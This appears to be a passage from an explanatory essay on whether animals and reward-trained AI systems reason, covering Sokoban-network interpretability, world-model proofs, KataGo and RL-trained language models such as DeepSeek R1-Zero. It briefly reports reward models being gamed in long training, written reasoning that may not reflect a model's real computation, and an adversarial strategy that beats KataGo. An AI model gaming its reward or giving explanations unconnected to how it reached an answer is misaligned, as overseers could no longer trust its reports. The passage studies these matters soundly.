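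One of her illustrations is Sarah Boysen's work with chimpanzees that had learned numerals. A chimpanzee saw two dishes of candy and pointed to one. The experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee and gave the first chimpanzee the other dish. It should therefore have pointed to the smaller amount, but chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger one. When numerals replaced the candy in the dishes, they pointed to the smaller number and got more. When real candy was put back in the dishes, they pointed to the larger amount again.

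The chimpanzees may have understood the arrangement even though they couldn't apply it to candy. People also take a second helping when the dish is in front of them, even when they know it will make them feel ill. Hurley would need evidence of flexibility within the island, such as an immediate switch to the larger numeral when the experimenter reverses who gets which dish. Without such evidence, an island could be so small that it contained only a habit. Brandom's parrot doesn't have even a small island, because it makes a single response and has no use for it.

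### Buckner's lowest bounds

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2017), Cameron Buckner looked for the least that could count as inference. On his account, an animal can judge how well an option suits its goal by comparing the present situation with kinds of situation it already knows. He also claims, in a passage quoted in Kever's *Do animals think rationally?* (2017), that some animals have an inner signal of their confidence in that judgment and can use it to choose among options. This gives the animal some control over its conclusions without requiring it to describe how it reached them.

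Kever reports two of his examples. Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park judge how dangerous people are by their ethnic group, sex and age. Maasai men sometimes kill elephants, while Kamba men, and women and children of both groups, do not. In the Selous Game Reserve, lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe can crush a lion's skull with a kick, but they have reportedly learned to attack giraffes in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes get stuck or trip.

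The elephants may only have learned to fear certain combinations of sights and sounds, which would make them better versions of the parrot. The lions seem a little more promising because they set aside a general rule when the ground changes, but a lion could have learned from a few lucky chases that giraffes on sand are food. Neither example shows the confidence signal at work.

Some experiments test for it more directly. Dolphins and rhesus monkeys have to tell two stimuli apart, but can decline and take an easier task with a smaller reward. They decline more often when the difference is so slight that their answers become unreliable. Reward learning could produce this without any sense of confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the easy task always earns 0.6. If the animal is right nine times in ten on clear pictures and half the time on blurred ones, answering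 earns an average of 0.9 on clear pictures and 0.5 on blurred ones. A model-free learner would soon decline whenever a picture was blurred. An animal that declined at the right moments in an entirely new task, before receiving any rewards there, would be much better evidence for Buckner's view.

Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* lists eight kinds of flexibility that psychologists look for. It counts a process as cognitive if the process shows enough of them because of a shared mechanism, so no single test is decisive. One of his examples is backward blocking. An animal learns that a light and a tone together bring food, and later that the light alone does. It then responds less to the tone, although it hasn't heard the tone in the meantime. The simple prediction-error rule can't explain this, because it adjusts values only for signals that are present. Later associative models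 can, but Buckner doesn't think this rules out cognition.

The evidence closest to meeting Korsgaard's demand comes from chimpanzees. In posts about a study in *Science*, Sanford (2025) describes showing chimpanzees food in a box, then revealing that the box contained a sticker that looked like food. She reports that the animals re-evaluated their old evidence, and that models of rational reasoning best explained their choices. If so, a chimpanzee can respond to discovering that its reason was bad. A simpler possibility is that the latest look at the box replaced the earlier one. To exclude that, an experimenter could let a chimpanzee choose a box because it rattles, then show it a pebble making the same rattle somewhere else. The animal would learn nothing new about its own box except that the rattle was poor evidence of food.

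### What a trainer could reward

Suppose a trainer tries to give Brandom's parrot what it lacks. She rewards it for accepting "colored" after "red" and for refusing "green". Twenty color words make 190 pairs, and a bird that memorized them all would only have learned 190 more responses. So she trains it on 150 pairs and tests it on the other 40 without rewards. If it does well, it has learned something general about which colors exclude which. She could then change the lighting, as in the tie shop, and see whether the bird stops both calling a tie green and fetching it when asked for a green one.

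A skeptic can object that rewards go to what the trainer observes. If she rewards the parrot for adding "because it's scarlet", she makes it more likely to say so, whether or not the scarlet affected its answer. Boghossian uses a similar point against the suggestion that a person's reasons are whatever they would cite if asked. What they would cite is evidence of their reasons, but citing something doesn't make it a reason, because a reason must have led them to the belief at the time. Training on explanations alone could therefore teach a parrot to explain its answers fluently without having reasons for them. The same doubt arises about the steps a language model writes out before its answer.

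The trainer's best answer is to discredit some of the bird's evidence and reward the bird only if it drops the conclusion that depended on that evidence and keeps its other conclusions. She can use new evidence each time, so that no memorized response will earn the reward. A bird that learned to do this would be responding to whether its grounds were good. That is most of what Korsgaard's woman does on the wet pavement, and children also learn to do it partly through approval and correction.

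The skeptic can still say that the parrot has only acquired a more complicated disposition. Boghossian holds that no set of dispositions amounts to following a rule. Dispositions are finite, he argues, while a rule covers endlessly many cases, and a thinker's rule is supposed to explain her dispositions. But a child's dispositions are finite too, and we don't conclude that she never learns to infer. If rule-following can't be analyzed, as Boghossian suggested in 2012, then he can't say what the child's training gave her that the parrot's could not. He can say that we hold the child, but not the parrot, responsible for jumping to conclusions. That may be a good reason to treat them differently, but the parrot could have dropped "green" because the light was bad even if it lacks responsibility.

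## A puzzle-playing program trained only by reward

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, so they can check what caused its output more directly than a trainer can check whether seeing scarlet made a parrot answer "red". Several teams have done this with networks that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone.

### Boxes that get stuck

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. She can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Other mistakes are harder to see. If two boxes have to go through the same corridor and she leaves the first one in the way, the second may never get past. Because of mistakes like these, a player who always makes the move that looks best at the time will often lose.

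In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on about 900,000 of these puzzles by model-free methods, without giving it a planner or telling it what a push does. The network's memory, which carries over from one move to the next, has three layers, each laid out like the board with a set of numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. Each update applies the same calculation at every square, mainly using the numbers for that square and its neighbors. The network then outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the total reward to come.

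In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design. It received a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and lost 0.1 for every step. Finishing a four-box puzzle in 30 steps therefore earned 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. If the network had predicted a total of 9, the prediction error was 2, and training made the moves it had chosen a little more probable.

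The engineers did help the network by giving it a memory shaped like the board. When Guez and his colleagues tried a similar network whose memory was a plain list of numbers, it solved 74 percent of the test puzzles, while the network with the board-shaped memory solved 99 percent. But a board-shaped memory contains no routes and no rule about when a box is stuck, so the network still had to learn those from reward.

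### Better play after a pause

The network solved 99 percent of the test puzzles. They were new to it, so it couldn't have solved them by storing a response to each board. Another program, with built-in machinery for simulating the future, solved 84 percent. When the researchers used seven boxes instead of four, the board-shaped network's performance fell by only 3.5 percent.

Guez and colleagues also made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move, while the board stayed unchanged. On puzzles of medium difficulty, this raised the success rate by about 5 percent. This is some evidence that the networks used the extra steps for useful computation, since a delay wouldn't improve a merely habitual response.

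Taufeeque's team looked at puzzles that the network solved only if it was made to wait first. Without the wait, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps first eliminated about three quarters of these early circles. The team then trained networks that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. Standing still replaced much of the circling. Training by reward had apparently taught the network to delay when its next move might be one it couldn't undo.

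Guez and his colleagues judged whether a network plans by its behavior, and asked what else one would call a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. That is a fair question about the word "planning", but answering it doesn't explain how the network chooses. A network that only counted the walls around each box would also do better after a pause if it needed several updates to finish counting.

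### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plan itself. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

They looked for the sequences with linear probes. A probe is a simple program that takes some of a network's internal numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict a fact. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the memory held for that square. It had only 160 weights, 32 for each of its five possible answers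 (up, down, left, right and never).

A powerful enough probe might compute the solution itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. To guard against this, the researchers kept the probes small and trained others only on the picture of the board. The probes trained on the network's memory did far better. At about the same time, Taufeeque's team found that a similar probe correctly predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

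The guesses usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. Bush and his colleagues watched these routes develop during the first few moves. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one puzzle, the network's first route for a box was short but impossible, and the network replaced it with a longer one that worked. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. The arrows also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen further updates.

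This is good evidence for the first requirement but weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers picked the examples and a route can disappear without being evaluated.

### Changing the plan

The third requirement is the hardest to test by reading alone, because a probe might pick up numbers that accompany the network's choice without affecting it. A fuel gauge similarly predicts how far a car will go, but pushing the needle to "full" won't take the car any further, because the needle and the range both depend on the fuel. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) notes that in language models, the features easiest to decode aren't always the main causes of the output.

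An experimenter can test whether the probe has found the network's plan by changing the numbers in the network's memory and seeing how the network's moves change. Bush and his colleagues did this with 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the weights that the probe used to detect "never" to the memory at squares on the short path. At the start of the long path, they added the weights for the direction the path led. If the probe had found the plan, the network should now take the long path and still solve the puzzle.

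It did so in 99 percent of cases when the researchers changed the third layer of the memory, and in 28 percent when they made random changes of similar size. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make the network push a box the long way round, and succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for random changes. Changing the first layer was less effective, with 56 percent against 32. The comparison with random changes matters because any large disturbance might put the network off its usual path, but a random one would not normally make it follow one particular other path to the end.

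The researchers had designed these puzzles by hand, each with a clear choice. Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes at arbitrary moments in difficult standard puzzles, with more mixed results. Changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual direction as intended 49 percent of the time. The rate rose to 82 percent when they counted a success if any other direction worked without getting the box obviously stuck. For the player's own steps, the figures were only 7 and 21 percent. When the team stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan.

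The low success rate for the player's steps came at least partly from the probes, so it doesn't show that the network has a real plan only for the boxes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined what each of the 32 numbers per square in each layer does and found that many directly represent movement in one direction. The earlier probes had put weight on these numbers, but also on others that were merely correlated with them. When the team changed the right numbers directly, the success rate for the player's steps rose from 21 to 53 percent. They think the remaining failures come from moments when the player is pushing a box, because the box's route then determines the next step. A probe can therefore predict well without identifying the numbers that drive behavior.

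The researchers also tested whether the network needs to remember the plan. Across the three layers, 59 of the 96 kinds of number represented routes. Erasing what those 59 had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 58 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by about 10 percent. Part of that gap could be due to erasing more kinds of number, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the solve rate by 41 percent.

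### How a route grows

The network first marks the squares next to boxes and targets. Suppose a target is three squares to the right of a box. The number for "push right" becomes high at the box's square. At the next update, a fixed pattern of connection strengths raises the "push right" number one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another pattern extends the route backward from the target, and the two ends meet. Other patterns let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight.

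If the route runs into a wall, the number at the wall becomes negative. The patterns that extend routes then carry this negative value back along the route and erase the route, so a different one can form. When there are two possible routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

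This is at least part of a model of the game, since the connections reflect where a box will be after each push and which pushes are impossible, and nobody built it in. The backward spread from the target resembles conditioned reinforcement, by which simulated apes came to value a tool because it had led to food. But the apes' values spread backward over many trials with the same tool, while the spread in the Sokoban network happens within a puzzle that is new to it, often before it has pushed a box.

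Taufeeque's team had earlier tentatively doubted that the network searches, since they couldn't find a place where it stored a value for each plan. Bush's team thought that its method closely resembled a search from both ends. The suppression between routes supports Bush's view, because it is a way of comparing alternatives and keeping one. The comparison is crude, however, because the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though training penalized the network for every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects to its target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

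After the researchers replaced the final part of the network so that it could handle larger boards, it also failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16 squares, no matter how much time it had. Longer routes seem to fade before they are complete. Making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong let the network solve one puzzle on a 40 by 40 board, which is strong evidence that the researchers had correctly identified what these connections do.

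The 2025 team found the same patterns in four other networks that they trained separately, so the findings don't depend on a single network. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks that carry a memory between moves with networks that don't. The best network with a memory had four layers and outscored the best one without, which had eight. We would expect this if a network with a memory can spread planning over several moves.

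### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

A single network is limited evidence for a claim about reward learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical argument that applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it learned. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, in each state, will lead to each next state.

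They assume a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent must also accept goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach A, then B", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's competence is measured by δ, its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60 percent of the time.

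Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70 percent of the time, and someone who has never seen the lever wants to learn this figure from a robot that is good at following instructions. She offers the robot two goals and has it turn left or right first to show which one it chooses. Both goals require pulling the lever ten times, but the first is met if the hatch opens at most six times and the second if it opens more than six times. The second has a probability of about 0.65, so a good robot chooses it. She then moves the dividing line from six to seven. "At most seven" has a probability of about 0.62, so the robot switches to the first goal. She can tell from where it switches that the hatch opens about seven times in ten.

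A less competent robot might choose wrongly when the two probabilities are close, which would blur her estimate. More pulls would sharpen it. Richens and his colleagues prove that if P is the true probability, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Raising δ to 0.5 with n = 101 raises the limit only to 0.09, so an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a good deal about its world. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the limit is about 0.015 when n = 101 and δ = 0.1. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about that event.

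The argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. To choose well, it only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants. If one action has a 90 percent chance of success and another has 50, the best choice is the same as it would be if the chances were 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from such an agent's choices.

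*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see everything. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. But the extended result still covers only worlds in which an agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The Sokoban network also pursues only one goal, whereas the proof depends on giving an agent many.

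A more basic limitation is that an agent can "contain" a model in this sense without using it. An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal would pass the test, because someone could recover the probabilities from its entries, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens and his colleagues acknowledge that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it. They conclude that no one can train a general agent without its learning a world model. That seems right for their sense of the term, but we still have to look inside an agent to learn whether it works anything out.

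### Programs with a search built in

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It had much more help than the Sokoban network, because its engineers gave it the rules and a search procedure. Before each move, it uses the rules to generate positions that might follow, and a neural network estimates how promising each one is. The search combines these estimates and usually finds a better move than the network would suggest alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the results of the search and of the finished games.

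Engineers wrote the part of AlphaZero that considers consequences, so no probe is needed to show that it does. This also makes AlphaZero a poor example of reward producing the ability to plan. It mainly learned which moves are worth considering and which positions are good. The Sokoban network is better evidence, though it plays a much simpler game.

Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee good judgment. KataGo, a similar program for Go, plays better than any person. Researchers trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses and found a strategy that could beat it badly. In these games, KataGo forms a large ring of stones and fails to detect the danger to the ring until it is too late. The opponent was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. A strong amateur also learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had the correct rules, but its search relied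 on estimates that were wrong for these positions. People with far less skill could see the danger by following the ring around and counting.

Some programs learn a world model instead of receiving one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of these programs on simple control tasks, such as swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave each program's model a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with what had happened. Two of the three kinds could earn high rewards even when their models predicted badly just a few steps ahead. When the programs learned from images, their predictions about the pole went wrong within 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that other parts of the programs may have learned shortcuts or compensated for the errors. So a program can succeed even when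 the component its designers call a world model is inaccurate. The Sokoban network can plan without any component called a world model.

### How far the Sokoban network reasons

The network easily meets the loosest definition of reasoning, since it uses the present board to form fitting expectations about where the boxes will go. It also meets the more demanding one, which requires working out the consequences of untried options. It combines what it has learned about pushes on individual squares into a route on a board it has never seen. Cook and Fowler's pigeons kept pushing a box they couldn't stand on, but the network can abandon a blocked route before making any push along it. The experiments in which researchers changed the route justify this conclusion. Without them, a sophisticated set of habits would remain a reasonable explanation.

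This ability is confined to one game, so it is a good example of what Hurley called an island of practical rationality. Within the game, the network is fairly flexible. It adjusts its routes when the experimenters add or remove walls, and it forms plans even when they have removed the player from the board.

It is less clear whether the network meets the taking condition. A wall leads it to drop a route, and a wall is a reason to drop one. The network does this by passing a negative number from square to square, which doesn't count against it any more than working by association would count against a person. Its preference for short routes is a better reason for doubt. A person who takes the shorter of two paths because it is shorter will change her mind if she learns that her map is out of scale. The network takes whichever route connects first. It has no separate estimate of length that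 could be mistaken, and nobody has shown that it can discount information on the board. Researchers could test this by adding puzzles in which a colored border means that some of the walls are false. After training on a few such borders, a network that could treat a wall as doubtful evidence should reopen only the routes that those walls had blocked, including on boards where it was never rewarded for doing so.

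## Language models rewarded for correct answers

Unlike the Sokoban network, which began its training by reward with no prior experience, a language model first goes through pretraining. In this stage it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of human text, including many worked solutions to problems. Engineers can then give it new problems and reward it for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether the reward teaches the model to reason or only makes it better at using what it had already learned from human text.

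### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. It started from a pretrained model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Engineers usually have a pretrained model imitate solutions written by people before rewarding it. DeepSeek skipped that stage because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model might find for itself.

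DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The model wrote 16 solutions to every question. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one or, for coding tasks, ran the code on test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model also earned a reward for using the markers properly, but nobody graded its reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to judge the solutions, because a model in long training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

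The training method scores each solution against the others that the model wrote for the same question. Take a group of eight solutions, all in the proper format, of which two are correct. The average reward for correctness is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The score for a solution with reward r is

A = (r − average) / (standard deviation)

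Each correct solution therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The reward for format cancels out because it was the same for all eight solutions. The numerator is a prediction error that uses the group's average instead of a stored value V. Training adjusts the connection strengths to make the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

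A correct solution scores higher when fewer of the model's solutions to the same problem are correct. If one solution in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65, whereas if seven are correct, each of them scores about +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every solution scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, had their model try each problem eight times and discarded the problems it always or never solved.

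The method is crude in that every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, even those in a passage that didn't help reach the answer. The engineers limited how much a single update could change the model, and penalized it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which they replaced every 400 training steps.

### Higher scores and longer solutions

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. During training, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Using its most common answer over repeated attempts raised the rate to 86.7 percent. Both final rates are well above the average for human entrants. Newer models have since outperformed R1-Zero, but it is still a useful case because DeepSeek published so much about its training. Scientific American's *Secrets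 of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls DeepSeek's work "quite influential".

The solutions also grew longer, until the model was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. It began to check its work and to try a second approach when the first went badly. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from partway through training, in which the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "wait" three times and went back to the beginning. At about this stage of training, "wait" suddenly became much more common in its solutions.

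The engineers contributed to the growing length, although DeepSeek attributes it entirely to the model's own adaptation. After 8,200 steps they doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the length and the scores jumped at that point. The steady growth before the change is better evidence of the model's own adaptation. Reward can explain that growth, because a solution in which the model corrects a mistake is more likely to end in the right answer, so checking becomes more common even though nobody rewards it directly. The Sokoban network learned to pause before a risky push in much the same way.

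The word "wait" is weak evidence by itself that a model has noticed a mistake. People write it when they notice one, and a model could have copied the word along with the habit of starting again. An experimenter could find out more by planting an error in half of a set of unfinished solutions and letting the model continue them all. If the model went back about as often when there was nothing to correct, its "wait" would be a habit rather than a sign that it had noticed a mistake.

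### What the model had before the reward

R1-Zero learned to reason from its pretraining text as well as from reward. The "zero" in its name means that it went from pretraining to reward without first imitating specially prepared solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and computer code, and so a lot of written reasoning. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions from the start, and training could reward the good ones. Some of the web pages in the pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have learned indirectly from other trained systems. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly finds that pretrained models can already carry out individual steps of complex reasoning.

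Without pretraining, this method would hardly have worked. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular five-token answer on average once in 10²⁵ attempts. Every solution in every group would score zero, and training would not change the model. The Sokoban network could learn without pretraining because it had only a few moves to choose from and earned a reward for each box it put on a target.

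### Giving the pretrained model more attempts

If reward only selects abilities the pretrained model already has, that model should be able to solve the same problems, though less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.994. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts is therefore a rough measure of how many it can solve at all.

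Yue's team took a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters and rewarded it for correct answers to 2,000 competition problems. After 450 steps, its success rate on a single attempt at those problems had risen from 9.9 to 42.5 percent. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts had fallen from 67.2 to 64.3 percent, and from 69.1 to 63.9 percent on similar problems it hadn't trained on. The reward had made the model much more reliable but had slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

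The team found the same pattern in models that other groups had trained. On thirty AIME problems, one pretrained model solved 23 when it had enough attempts. The version trained by reward solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the rewarded model solved 20, and the model it started from solved all but one of those. The programming result matters because it is nearly impossible for a program to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

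Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the pretrained model was to write solutions that a rewarded model had produced. These solutions were about as probable as the pretrained model's own more typical ones. This part of the evidence is thin, since it comes from only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model and school-level word problems. On 29 of the problems, the pretrained model's most probable answer was wrong and the rewarded model's was right. The pretrained model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. The paper finds that a short period of reward mainly teaches a model to set out its work in a stable format that helps it use abilities it already has.

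### How reward selects a method

The experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026) help explain these results because the researchers controlled which methods the models had seen. They first trained models to imitate solutions to short arithmetic puzzles. Some models saw only solutions that worked forward, some only solutions that worked backward, and others a random mixture. Each direction suited one type of puzzle. The researchers then used reward to train the models on longer puzzles of both types.

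The forward-only models leveled off at about 60 percent correct and the backward-only models at about 50 percent. Both kept failing on the puzzles that didn't suit their method, and reward never led them to the other method. The models with both methods learned which one to use on each puzzle and got better at using it. They are like the learner that used reward to choose between two ready-made rules for finding food in boxes.

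Adding a few worked solutions to training by reward can increase the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. Ordinary training by reward gets little from such problems because a group of solutions that are all wrong has no effect. They had the model imitate worked solutions to twenty of these problems before resuming the rewards, and repeated this cycle for a total of three rounds. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with reward alone. Two of the three test sets contain only thirty problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by over three points, but the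 gap is large for so few worked solutions.

The quality of the examples matters as well. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to solve problems with software tools. After imitating complete records of someone using the tools, and before any training by reward, the model solved 76 percent of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. It solved only 35 percent when the examples were instead solutions with the tools' outputs inserted afterward.

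### Whether longer training adds something new

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would get past the pretrained model's limits. Over 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, their model generated only about 460,000 solutions, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Their model also went through the same 2,000 problems nearly 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its much larger set 1.6 times. So much repetition could have narrowed what the smaller model could do. But the team found the same narrowing in the other models they tested, which did not come from this run.

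Some longer training runs look more like discovery. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress for a long time on tasks such as writing a program to simulate bouncing balls, then suddenly began to succeed. The paper presents this as support for the view that reward can lead a model to new strategies. But a sudden rise could also come from a method that the model already had and almost never used. If a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about one in every 63 groups of 16 attempts will contain one. When one appears, it scores about +3.87, which makes similar solutions more likely, so they are rewarded more often. The success rate would then rise very slowly at first and quickly later, without any new method.

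*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that sustained training produces a real but modest improvement in reasoning, in addition to a much larger effect from better formatting.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, and the pretrained model gets each step right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If reward raises the chance of getting each step right to 95 percent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The pretrained model could already produce each step, but in practice it could not produce the solution. We usually credit someone with finding a new proof even if she already knew every move in it. Yue and colleagues recognize that their test depends on a reasonable limit on the number of attempts, since even random typing would eventually produce any proof.

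The evidence suggests that a few hundred training steps with reward mostly make a model's existing methods more reliable. It doesn't show that this holds for every model trained by reward, because the most careful comparisons used small models and brief training. Even if long training does produce new methods, it starts from reasoning steps that people wrote down.

### Right answers from wrong steps

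A reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model got there. Yue and colleagues worried that a model given hundreds of attempts might reach a right answer by luck, so they read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The pretrained model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it wrote at least one solution with sound reasoning. The rewarded model also solved 25, and it reasoned soundly at least once for 23. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were five out of six for the pretrained model and four out of six for the rewarded one.

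Such checks are hard to do well. To show how well the pretrained model can reason, the team prints the model's solution to a problem about a town of 900 people. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own exactly two of these things, and 234 own exactly three. The question is how many own all four. After several false starts, including one where it writes that the number of residents can't be negative, the model sets up the right equation and correctly gets 73.

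But its arithmetic is wrong. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It also adds 437 and 468 to get 805, when the sum is 905. Both totals are 100 too low, and the mistakes cancel because the model subtracts one total from the other. Earlier it had correctly written 905. If it had used that figure with 1,924, it would have concluded that 39⅔ people owned all four things.

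One flawed example doesn't overturn the team's conclusion, which the programming tests also support. But it suggests that people who already know an answer is right may read the steps too generously. A training program that checks only the answer would have rewarded both mistakes.

Even so, rewarding answers can favor good reasoning on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it does, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if the reasoning is correct too. To see how rewarding answers can favor sound reasoning, suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half are unsound and do so 20 percent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. Measured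 in standard deviations from that average, a sound solution's reward is about +0.7 on average and an unsound one's is about −0.7. This advantage disappears if bad reasoning reaches the right answer as often as good reasoning, as it may when the answer is easy to guess.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

A model's written reasoning can be sound and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. But R1-Zero differs from a parrot rewarded for adding "because it's scarlet", since nobody rewarded the model for plausible explanations. What it wrote between the markers persisted through training because it helped to produce right answers, or at least didn't make them less likely.

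The design of language models also gives a general reason to expect that written steps can help them solve problems. A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to write something. If it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of this kind can solve more types of problem with written steps than without them.

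The same paper cites a finding by Pfau and colleagues that, on some tasks, a model did just as well when it wrote meaningless filler in place of its reasoning, although it failed if it had to answer at once. It apparently used the extra tokens to calculate, as the Sokoban network used its pauses, and the calculation didn't appear in the text. So we can't conclude that a model is following what it writes just because it improves when it writes more.

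R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution, which made the solution hard to read. When DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this made the model slightly worse at solving problems. This is a small piece of evidence that the text these models write affects their answers, since otherwise the choice of language should have made no difference. However, the drop was small, and any added requirement might have made the model somewhat worse.

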